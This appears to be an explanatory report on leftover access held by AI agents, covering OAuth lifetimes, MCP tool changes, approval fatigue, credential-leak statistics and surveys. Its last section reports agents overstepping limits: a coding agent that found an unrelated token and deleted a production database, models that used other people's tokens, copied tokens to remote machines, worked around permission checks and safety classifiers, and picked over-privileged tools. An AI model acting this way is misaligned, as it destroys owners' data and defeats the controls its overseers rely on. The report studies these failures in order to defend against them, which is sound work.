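The token, the grant and the identity have separate lifetimes here, as they did for the nightly report, and the last column depends on all three. People tend to quote the token's lifetime as if it described all three, as when a vendor assures customers that its agent uses only one-hour tokens.

Suppose the employee approves the expense agent's access to the mailbox at 9:00 on Monday. The agent receives a one-hour access token and a refresh token, and files the claims by 9:20. The access token expires at 10:00, but the agent can still use the refresh token to get a new one-hour access token almost immediately, even at 3:00 on Thursday morning while the employee is asleep. A list of valid access tokens made at noon on Monday would therefore miss this agent's access. The agent could get a new token at any time in a 30-day month, although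 its task took only 20 minutes. This is standing access because nobody has to approve each request, and it is also leftover access because the claims are finished.

The one-hour limit helps only if a thief gets just the access token. A thief who takes over the agent's machine also gets the refresh token and whatever the application uses to identify itself, and can get new access tokens for as long as the grant lasts.

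OAuth sets no lifetime for refresh tokens, so the draft standard *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes that the authorisation server tell the application how long it may hold the refresh token without using it and how long the person's authorisation lasts.

In Watson's example, a person authorises an application for 10 days, and the server requires the application to use its refresh token at least once every 7 days. On day 0 the server returns two lifetimes, 7 days for the refresh token and 10 days for the authorisation. If the application uses the token on day 2, these become 7 and 8 days. If it uses the token on day 7, both are 3 days, because a refresh token must not outlive the authorisation. After day 10 the application has to ask the person again. If it leaves its first refresh token unused for 8 days, it gets an error, even though the authorisation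 has 2 days left.

The 7-day rule and the 10-day rule remove different kinds of leftover access. A limit on idle time removes the access of an agent that somebody switched off and forgot, and Google's six-month rule does the same more slowly. Neither affects an agent that keeps running. If the employee forgets to cancel the expense agent's daily check of the mailbox, every check resets the idle timer, and the access can outlast the claims by years. Only an end date on the grant would stop this. Watson's draft lets a server omit that date, leaving the authorisation with no fixed upper limit, or return a very large number, such as ten years in seconds.

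Identities can outlast both tokens and grants. South distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing the agent, and warns that revocation alone may leave the identity's registration and its trust relationships with other systems in place. The identity then stays dormant until someone issues it a new credential. Deleting the identity first can also leave grants behind, as happens with deleted service accounts in Google Cloud.

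The agent's running instance ends first, often within minutes. NIST says that companies commonly deploy short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials and authorisations need to be just as short-lived.

### Tools that change after approval

An agent's reach can also widen while its grants stay the same. An MCP server sends the agent's application a list of tools, each with a name, a description that the model reads, and an input schema, which is a formal list of the values the tool accepts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a server can add, remove or modify tools during a session and notify the application, which then fetches the new list. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) classifies how servers change over time. Some changes only reword a description, but others add a tool, add an optional input to an existing tool or replace a tool with a new implementation.

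Suppose the mail server offers a tool called "send claim summary", which takes a claim number and emails the summary to the finance team. An update adds an optional input for the recipient's address. The tool's name and the server's key stay the same, but the agent can now send summaries to anyone, and so can a stranger who plants instructions in an email the agent reads.

The update's effect depends on what the key allows. If the key allows mail only to the finance team, the mail system will reject mail to any other address. If the key allows mail to anyone, only the tool's short list of inputs limited the agent, and whoever maintains the tool can remove that limit without the employee knowing. Broad static keys, which NIST criticises for other reasons, therefore also make changes to tools more dangerous.

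Combining new tools can have a similar effect. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email. Each permission may be reasonable on its own, but the token can't encode a rule against emailing confidential documents to outsiders.

*SchemaCaps* (2026) checked how common software responded, as of 30 September, when an approved tool's input schema widened. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, derives a tool's identifier from its name, so in agent mode it kept earlier approvals and silently used the new definition. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, indicated the same behaviour. The documentation for Claude Desktop and for Cursor, another code editor, was inconclusive. The security scanner mcp-scan looked for altered tools but compared only their descriptions, so it gave no warning when only the schema changed.

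*SchemaCaps* proposes asking the user to approve a tool again only when a change to its schema widens what the tool can do, or when the check can't tell whether it does. Asking after every change would have meant 2,004 new requests for approval in the updates the paper examined, 807 of them for nothing more than a new description or title. The proposed rule avoids many of these requests, but it will miss a server that changes a tool's behaviour while leaving the schema alone or narrowing it. Developers have to choose between missing some changes and interrupting users so often that they stop reading the requests.

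### Tired approvers

Instead of having standing access, an agent could ask a person to approve each sensitive step, but NIST warns against relying on this too heavily. An agent that asks too often trains its user to click "allow" without thinking, so the approval is no longer evidence that anyone considered the action. NIST compares the problem to an attack on login systems in which thieves send a victim repeated phone notifications until the victim approves one. NIST adds that MCP servers can ask the user for extra information during a task, a feature called elicitation, and that a server could use it to request a password, which MCP's rules warn against.

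Most of the evidence on approval fatigue concerns coding agents, which ask before running commands on a developer's machine. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, which is a better measure. According to Hyrax's article on the change, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent once they had answered 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was arguing for replacing manual approval with that classifier and says the new mode lets its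 agent work longer without interruption.

People approve agents' requests partly because they are tired and partly because they can't assess what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little. For instance, it might show a command to run a set-up script but not what the script would do.

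People do pay attention to some requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, but only 3 percent of single prompts. A plan tells them what the agent is trying to do, which a single command often doesn't. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have stopped checking each step and begun watching the work as a whole.

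Fatigue also leads users to grant standing access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that coding agents such as Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or give broader permission for a session or longer. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts because they were tired or short of time, and the study cautions that repeated approval may not mean growing trust. When a developer chooses the broader option to stop the prompts, the permission is stored in the agent's own settings, so the mail system's administrator won't find it when reviewing who has access to mail. In Claude Code, such rules match tools by name. If a developer permanently allowed "send claim summary" when it could write only to the finance team, the rule would still apply after the tool was changed to write to anyone.

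## How fast does leftover access build up, and how much is there?

How much leftover access a company has depends on how many credentials it creates and how long each one keeps working once nobody needs it. Vendors and researchers have counted new credentials far more often than they have measured how long removal takes. A small model shows why that delay matters so much.

### A model with two rates

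Let N be the number of working credentials in a company and λ (lambda) the number that people and agents create each month. Let μ (mu) be the fraction of the working credentials that expire or that somebody removes each month. The stock then changes at the rate

dN/dt = λ − μN

When a company has few credentials, it removes few, so the total grows by nearly λ a month. Removals rise with the total until they equal the number of credentials created each month, and the total levels off at λ/μ. In this model a credential lasts 1/μ months on average, so that level is the number created each month multiplied by the average life in months. A company that starts with no credentials has (λ/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)) after t months.

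As a made-up example, suppose a company creates 200 credentials a month for its agents. If they last 2 months on average, the total levels off at 400. If they last 36 months, it levels off at 7,200, even though the same agents are doing the same work.

| Time since the company started | Average life 2 months | Average life 36 months | No removal at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 399 | about 2,040 | 2,400 |
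| 5 years | 400 | about 5,840 | 12,000 |
| Settled level | 400 | 7,200 | none |

After one year, the slow company has only about 2,040 of its eventual 7,200, while a company that never removed anything would have 2,400. A count taken that early is therefore a poor way to tell whether a company cleans up after its agents.

If each credential is needed for 2 months, about 400 of the slow company's 7,200 are still needed at any time, and the other 6,800 are leftover access. The expense agent needed its grant for 20 minutes. If all 200 credentials a month were for tasks that short, the company would on average need fewer than one of them at any moment, so nearly every working credential would be leftover.

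A small share of credentials that are never removed can matter more than the average life of the rest. Suppose the company removes 95 percent of its credentials after an average of 2 months but forgets the other 5 percent forever. The promptly removed ones level off at 380. The forgotten ones increase by 10 a month and reach 600 after five years, about 61 percent of the 980 live credentials. That share would keep rising, even though a manager who checked a sample of newly created credentials would find that the company dealt with 95 percent of them properly.

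Real companies break several of the model's assumptions. The model holds λ constant, but a company that is adopting agents creates more credentials each month. If creation grows at a steady rate g, the stock eventually grows at the same rate and equals λ/(μ + g), where λ is the number created in the current month. The model also gives a three-year-old credential the same chance of removal next month as a new one, which is doubtful if the people who understood the old one have left. And it treats removals as independent, so it can't describe a day on which a company replaces thousands of credentials after a breach.

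The total also depends on whether the company counts tokens or grants. An agent that renews a one-hour token around the clock uses about 730 tokens a month under a single grant. Grants are usually the better unit for agents, but most published figures cover keys and other secrets, because outsiders can find those.

### Secrets in public code

The largest count is in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves to a code repository. Like λ, this count is a flow, but it includes only leaked secrets, not keys that developers created and kept private.

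Public commits grew 43 percent to 1.94 billion, faster than leaks did. That works out to about 14.8 leaked secrets per 1,000 commits in 2025, down from about 15.7 the year before. People leaked more secrets because they published more code.

Not all of these secrets worked. GitGuardian counts strings with a distinctive format whether or not the key is still live. For types of secret that often produce false alarms, it counts a string only after an extra check when the string first appears. Of the 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files, it confirmed that 2,117 (8.8 percent) worked when it detected them. If the same share held for all 28.65 million secrets, about 2.5 million would have been live. This is only an illustration, because MCP settings contain a different mix of keys from other code, and some working secrets belong to services that offer no way to test them.

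The total also depends on the version of the detector. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) reported 23.77 million for 2024. The company then improved its filter for false alarms and reprocessed its data back to 2021, which lowered the 2024 figure to about 21 million. The 34 percent increase comes from comparing 2025 with the reprocessed figure, which is the right method. Comparing the two totals as first published would give 21 percent.

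GitGuardian found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in 2025, an increase of 81 percent and about 4.5 percent of the total. These are mostly keys for using AI, such as the 113,000 keys for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek. A DeepSeek key lets a program send questions to a model at the owner's expense, but it doesn't give an agent access to a mailbox or an accounting system. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many developers are building with AI than of how much access their agents hold. GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services during the year, which may explain part of the increase.

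The leak rate of AI-written code is more directly relevant, because a coding agent that pastes a key into a file creates another copy of it. GitGuardian reports that 3.2 percent of commits co-written by Claude Code leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by a line naming Claude as co-author, so it would have counted any without that line as human work. For much of the year, the commits it identified also had about twice as many lines as other commits, giving each more room for a secret.

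GitGuardian's monthly figures are inconsistent with its yearly average of 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, because the highest month, August, had only 31. The two figures may count different things, but the methodology includes no explanation. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for human developers, while monthly Claude Code commits had risen from 22 in January to 2.16 million. Coding agents may have raised the leak rate in mid-2025, but by the end of the year they were adding to the total number of leaked secrets mainly by writing more code.

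Public code holds only some of the copies. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through JavaScript packages and collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed what the malware took from 6,943 machines, 59 percent of them automated build servers. It found 33,185 unique secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked, and each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A company that counts every place it finds a key would therefore overestimate how many keys it has, but it would have a fair idea of the work needed to replace one.

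Of the 6,943 machines in the chart on GitGuardian's web page, 3,074 had more than 10 secrets, and about 29 percent had more than 20. The web page correctly gives the share with more than 10 as 44 percent, but the full report puts it at about 30 percent.

### How long exposed keys keep working

GitGuardian is also the best source on removal because it retests old leaks. In January 2025, it retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and nearly 70 percent still worked. It retested the same set in January 2026 and put the share at just over 64 percent. The 2025 analysis covered several years of leaks and followed more than 115,000 secrets that had worked when first found.

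These two results give a rough value for μ. Of every 70 secrets that worked in January 2025, about 64 still worked a year later, so owners or providers had disabled roughly 9 percent. GitGuardian gives only "nearly" 70 and "over" 64, so the true figure could be closer to 7 percent. At 9 percent a year, a credential would last about 11 years on average. The invented company creates 2,400 credentials a year, so its stock would level off at about 26,700, but getting close to that would take more than thirty years.

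That calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, and the evidence is against it. On its web page GitGuardian gives the share of secrets still working according to the year in which they leaked:

| Year of the leak | Still working |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2022 | 64% |

Secrets from 2025 had been public for about half a year on average, and 23 percent of them no longer worked. That share was 7 percentage points higher for 2024 secrets, another 4 points higher for 2023 and another 2 for 2022. These are different batches, so the differences may partly reflect changes in who was leaking what. But the 2022 batch, followed over time, shows the same slowing. It lost about 30 percent in its first two to three years, or some 14 percent a year, and then 9 percent in the next year.

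The model variant with forgotten credentials fits this pattern better than the simple version, because some owners act within weeks and many of the rest never act. But the forgotten share among leaked secrets looks much higher than the 5 percent in the invented example, and could be more than half. If GitGuardian's yearly shares applied to the invented company, about 6,650 of the 9,600 credentials it created over four years would still work. This estimate doesn't assume a constant rate.

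*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found faster removal on websites. The researchers scanned 10 million sites as a browser loads them, using data from September 2025. Their scanner flagged about 2 million possible keys for 14 services. They tested each one with a harmless request to the service, and 1,748 worked. Most of the others were never keys, because one pattern for GitHub tokens also matches ordinary tracking codes. The results are more informative for services whose keys have a distinctive format. Of the strings that looked like Stripe keys, 42 percent worked, compared with 18 percent for OpenAI, and most of the rest were real keys that somebody had already revoked.

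Older copies of the same websites showed that the 1,748 keys had been exposed for 12 months on average, and one for at least five years. About 10 percent disappeared in the first month after exposure. That is much faster than GitGuardian's 9 percent a year, but the two figures measure different events. A key can disappear from a website because the site's owner redesigned the page, and it may still work afterwards.

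Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the exposed keys, then tracked exposures and working keys separately. Within 14 days, exposures fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but working keys fell by only about a quarter, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had evidently deleted the key from the page without revoking it. By day 172, working keys were down to 660, but exposures had risen again to 1,019, probably because developers had accidentally republished the same keys.

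Revocation slowed sharply after the first emails took effect, from about 2.2 percent of the remaining keys a day in the first two weeks to about 0.17 percent a day over the following five months. The rate also varied widely by type of key, so any single value of μ is an average over very different services. Owners revoked 55 percent of the keys for Amazon's cloud within two weeks, but only one key each for Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly.

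Leaked keys may be a poor guide to agents' access, and could make it look either longer- or shorter-lived than it is. GitGuardian emails developers whose keys leak, and some providers disable keys that appear on GitHub, so unleaked credentials could well last longer. But people who paste keys into public code probably manage them less carefully than a company with a security team. GitGuardian's retests also cover only testable secrets that had lasted long enough to be confirmed, which favours static keys. An OAuth access token that expires in an hour will rarely appear, and a refresh token that an agent's application keeps on its own server won't appear at all.

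The mix of leaked secrets that still work also changes from year to year. GitGuardian found that cloud credentials rose from just under 10 percent of them in 2023 to almost 16 percent in 2024, while database credentials fell from over 13 percent to under 7 percent. Agents that mostly hold keys for mail, calendars and customer records would have a different mix.

GitGuardian can test whether a service accepts a key but not whether anyone still needs it, so a working key isn't necessarily leftover. Some of the 64 percent must belong to programs that run every day, whose owners don't know about the leak or are afraid that revoking the key would break something. The figure is therefore an upper limit on leftover access among those secrets. Whether a key is still needed hardly matters to attackers, but it affects estimates of how much access a company could safely remove.

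Counts of credentials also don't show how much access each one gives. Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub tokens that gave access to 9,720 repositories. One token opened 3,496 of them, while others opened none. A company that removed 90 percent of its leftover credentials might have removed very little of its leftover access if the ones it missed had the most access.

### What security teams report

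Surveys can cover systems inside companies that scanners can't reach, but they collect what people believe about those systems. The *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), from the security training and research organisation SANS Institute, covers over 500 security professionals, 85 percent of them in the United States. Of their organisations, 76 percent report growth in non-human identities, and 73 percent use "agentic AI or automations that require credentials". The second category is broad enough to include the nightly report from the beginning, so the survey doesn't show how many organisations use AI agents.

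Between 59 and 74 percent of organisations fail to rotate the majority of their non-human credentials every 90 days, which is a poor result but lower than the 92 percent most often quoted. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) found that only 8 percent rotate more than three quarters of their credentials that often, and 59 percent rotate fewer than half. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, another 15 percent don't know their rate. The 92 percent figure counts everyone outside the top 8 percent, including those who don't know and some 18 percent who apparently rotate between half and three quarters, which is a majority. The true share depends on how many of those who don't know their rate also rotate less than a majority.

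The magazine's headline also misreports the SANS finding as a 76 percent increase in non-human identities. SANS found that 76 percent of organisations had more of them than before, which would be true even if each of those organisations had added only one service account.

Rotation rates don't measure leftover access, because the new credential has the same permissions as the old one and N stays the same. A company could rotate every key on schedule, including the keys of agents it stopped using two years ago.

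The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, asked questions more closely related to leftover access in an online survey that collected 383 responses in August and September 2025. *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that more than 16 percent of organisations don't track the creation of new AI-related identities, and that 24 percent take more than a day to rotate or revoke a credential after it may have been exposed. The survey's press release adds that 78 percent lack policies for creating AI identities. According to SecurityBrief US, Oasis Security, which sells software for managing such identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the data.

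Demir and colleagues' emails provide a way to check the 24 percent. If the respondents are right, about three quarters of organisations would revoke an exposed credential within a day. Yet two weeks after the researchers began sending their warnings, about three quarters of the keys still worked. The comparison is rough because the emails reached only 71 percent of the sites, many of which had no security team, while the survey covered IT and security professionals who were presumably thinking of alarms they had noticed. But respondents may also have described the procedure their organisation is supposed to follow rather than what it does.

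In April, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported a later survey, commissioned by Token Security, in which 82 percent of organisations had unknown AI agents running in their systems and only 21 percent had a formal process for decommissioning agents. According to The Paypers, 418 IT and security professionals responded online in January 2026. The 82 percent figure counts an organisation with one unknown agent the same as an organisation with a thousand, and it doesn't show whether those agents had access to anything important. The 21 percent figure is more useful for estimating μ, since it suggests that in most organisations an agent's access ends only if somebody remembers to remove it. Some of the other 79 percent probably do remove access informally.

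These results all help the companies that paid for them sell tools for finding and managing non-human identities, but that doesn't make them false. GitGuardian has the same commercial interest and still published the fall in Claude Code's leak rate, which weakened its most quotable finding. SANS states that its sponsors had no role in the design, data collection or analysis. The more serious weakness is that respondents are guessing about things their organisations don't track. If they don't know how many agents their company runs, they can't know how many still have access they no longer need.

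The ratio of machine identities to human ones depends almost entirely on what counts as a machine identity. A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees and 3,000 service accounts has a ratio of 3 to 1. If it also counts its 12,000 API keys and OAuth grants, the ratio is 15 to 1. If one of its agents starts 5,000 short-lived instances a day, each with its own certificate, counting a year of them raises the ratio to more than 1,800 to 1. Those instances would make up nearly all of the total, even though their certificates expire on their own and leave no access behind. A company that replaced static keys with such certificates would improve its security while its ratio rose sharply.

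### Credentials in agents' tool servers

Academic studies of MCP servers come closest to measuring the access that agents use. Researchers have scanned the internet for servers, collected their code and searched their published settings, with very different results.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* found 7,973 live servers among 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices. About 41 percent of the live servers (3,233) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including phone numbers and home addresses.

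In the same study, the researchers could fully test 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and 81 of these (68 percent) also acted as OAuth clients of another platform. Such a server asks its users to approve access to their accounts elsewhere, so it holds tokens on behalf of many people, as Drift did. The study doesn't report how many tokens each server held or how many belonged to people who had stopped using it. The 119 are also a small and unrepresentative share of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, because the researchers had to leave out those that companies restricted to their own staff.

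*From REST to MCP* (2025) examined the code of 87 servers that connect agents to existing web APIs. Of these, 48 percent used an API key, 17 percent a bearer token and only 10 percent OAuth. OAuth is three times as common in the internet scan, but that doesn't mean practice improved between the two studies, because a server that many strangers use over the internet needs a way for each of them to log in, while a developer who runs one alone can paste in a key. Only about a quarter of the 87 servers let the user switch off some of their tools, so the others offered an agent every tool by default.

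Counts of leaked keys differ even more. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) ran a secret scanner over 5,659 server configurations from one public registry and reported 9 GitHub tokens, far fewer than the number of secrets GitGuardian found in MCP settings files. The paper's scan looked for tokens that would let an attacker take over a server's code, so it left out keys for mail, search or databases. Developers had also chosen to publish their configurations in the registry, while many of GitGuardian's files were presumably uploaded by accident. GitGuardian doesn't say how many MCP files it searched, so its count can't be turned into a rate.

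In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills leak credentials. A skill is a small package of instructions and scripts that a user installs to teach an agent a new task. The researchers scanned the code of a random 10 percent sample (17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a marketplace) and ran suspicious skills in a sealed environment with fake credentials. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills (3.1 percent), of which 83 were malicious. Another 107 had a real credential written into them by a careless developer. Because the sample was random, the whole marketplace probably contained about 1,100 skills with real credentials written into them.

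When the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6 percent of the 107 cases, a much better response than Demir and colleagues got. But anyone can copy a public repository, and secrets that developers had removed from the originals survived in more than 50 of these copies, called forks. Only revoking those secrets at the service that issued them would help.

| Source | What it examined | What it found | What it leaves open |
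|---|---|---|---|
| *A First Measurement Study* | 7,973 live servers on the internet | 41% with no authentication, 30% with OAuth, 29% with a static token or key | Credentials the servers hold for other services |
| *From REST to MCP* | Code of 87 servers | 48% with an API key, 10% with OAuth | How long the keys last |
| *A First Look* | 5,659 configurations in one registry | 9 GitHub tokens | Every other type of key |
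| GitGuardian | MCP settings files on public GitHub | 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them working | How many files it searched |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 agent skills | 107 with a credential written in | Keys that users add after installing |

MCP servers also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes four scans in July 2026. The third confirmed 464 servers, and 193 of these (41.6 percent) were missing from the fourth, three days later. Some may only have been offline or overlooked, since the scans found about 640 servers in total, while an outside estimate in May was over 21,000. Any that did close may have left behind the keys they used for other services, and nobody checked whether those keys still worked.

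There is a little evidence that credentials may keep working after the place they were exposed is closed off. GitGuardian found thousands of private code and software stores that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. About 18 percent of the Docker registries among them became inaccessible within weeks, but in several cases the credentials inside still worked.

### What nobody has counted

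Measuring leftover access directly requires three dates for each grant: when somebody approved it, when its purpose ended, and when it stopped working. None of these studies has all three. Scanners can detect when a key became public and whether it works today. A mail service records when it issued a refresh token and when an application last used it, but a forgotten agent that still checks the mailbox looks active. Only the person or company that gave the agent its task knows when the task ended, and few record it in a form that researchers could count.

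Several quantities in the model are therefore unknown for AI agents. Nobody appears to have published how many grants an agent collects in a month of ordinary work, what share of them outlast the task, or how long the leftover grants last. There are also no public counts of the refresh tokens MCP servers hold for users or the "always allow" rules developers have stored in their coding agents.

The available removal rates differ too much to fill the gap. If the invented company's credentials disappeared as fast as keys do from websites, about a tenth each month, the total would level off at roughly 2,000. At GitGuardian's 9 percent a year, it would level off at about 26,700. Which figure is closer for agents' grants depends on what their owners do after a task ends, and only respondents to surveys like the ones above have been asked about that.

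## What do AI agents do with access left over from other work?

When an agent's own access fails partway through a task, it sometimes looks for other access and uses what it finds. Several such cases came to light in 2026, mostly involving credentials created for another purpose. The expense agent differs slightly because it already holds its leftover grant and doesn't have to search. Some experiments approximate its situation by giving agents more permissions than their task needs.

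### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers rely on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), when he did not yet know whether the data could be recovered.

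According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane doesn't describe further. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. To do that it needed a Railway token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one deletion request, and the volume turned out to hold the production database. Railway's API required no confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

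Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request carried a valid, long-lived token with access to everything in the account, and that the API ran the deletion at once. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The account of what happened on PocketOS's side, including the mismatch and the search for a token, comes from Crane. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

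Crane and Railway disagree about how far the token's access could have been limited. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted to particular operations or environments, so each one can do anything. He also says nothing warned PocketOS of this. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but concedes that its set-up pages didn't make this option obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. In both accounts, a token for managing domains could delete a database. The token was standing access, but it may not have been leftover access, because Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS still used it to manage domains.

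The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the database, the agent listed rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A language model composes such an answer afterwards from the conversation so far, and an angry user's question encourages an admission. The answer may be right, but it isn't a record of what led to the deletion. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, and applied it to a database. It also didn't mention the token, which it needed to delete anything.

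PocketOS recovered its data from off-site copies that Railway kept in case of disaster, and Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April. Crane had first reported losing three months of bookings, because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that Railway restored the data within an hour. That hour must count from when Railway's staff began the work, since Crane had waited more than a day for an answer. While waiting, Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through its API.

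### What AI companies have disclosed

Anthropic had already seen Claude Opus 4.6 use other people's credentials in internal testing, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video by Papirus about the model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests). Someone at Anthropic asked the model to open a pull request, a proposal to merge new code, on GitHub. The model wasn't logged in, so it searched the system, found another person's access token and used it instead of asking for a credential. In another case, it needed an internal knowledge base but had no tool for reaching it, so it took a token for the workplace chat service Slack from the machine and used it to send a message. The video is a second-hand source and doesn't report how often this happened, but the GitHub case closely resembles the one at PocketOS.

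*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) recounts a similar case that OpenAI reported for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had asked the model only to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. Such copies can remain after the job ends, on a machine the tokens' owner may not think to check.

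Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives a rate for a broader kind of behaviour. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. All this occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single responses from the model). At that rate, a company whose agents produced a million completions a day could see up to 100 cases daily. The figure covers only what the monitors caught.

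It is hard to tell whether newer models use found credentials less often, because none of these disclosures tracks that behaviour across models. Related measures have mostly improved. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the rate of destructive actions fell from 25 percent to 0.8 percent over two generations, but also that early versions of the model stole credentials and hid their rule-breaking. Claude Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but Anthropic found it slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall and more willing to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. It was also among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, in which case a lower count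 of incidents would be less reassuring.

In July 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's test runs used key material that earlier agents had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations that month without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a model it was testing that month had created its own accounts. Access gained in these ways may be harder to track than a forgotten token because no employee decided to grant it.

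The July evaluations are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a later test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT users get.

### Agents with more permission than they need

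In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with excess permission they already hold. They wrote 544 simulated tasks, such as changing an employee's manager in a personnel system, and gave the agent six tools for each, any of which could complete the task alone. Three were ordinary tools with limited rights, and the other three had more power than the task required, such as the ability to write directly to the database and skip its checks. The agent's first call to an ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call would succeed.

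Six of the eleven models tested used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried in more than 30 percent of tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Repeated errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

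This count understates how often agents use more powerful tools than they need, because it leaves out cases where an agent turns to a powerful tool after each ordinary tool has failed once, even though a retry would have worked. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 tasks on eight models in October and counted with and without these cases. They also tested two additions to the prompt: a label on each tool showing how much power it had, and an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would do the job.

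| Model | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool at any point | Powerful tool at any point, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

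Kimi K2.5 eventually used a powerful tool in almost nine out of ten tasks, although it looks fairly careful in the first column. Labels alone mostly made agents try the ordinary tools first and then use a powerful one anyway. Adding the instruction, which also told them to retry at the same level, did more to keep them from using a powerful tool at all.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figures in the first two columns partly because it gave up early. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and reported that it couldn't do the job, so it completed only 19.9 percent of tasks. This might suit an owner worried about leftover access more than a user who wanted the job done.

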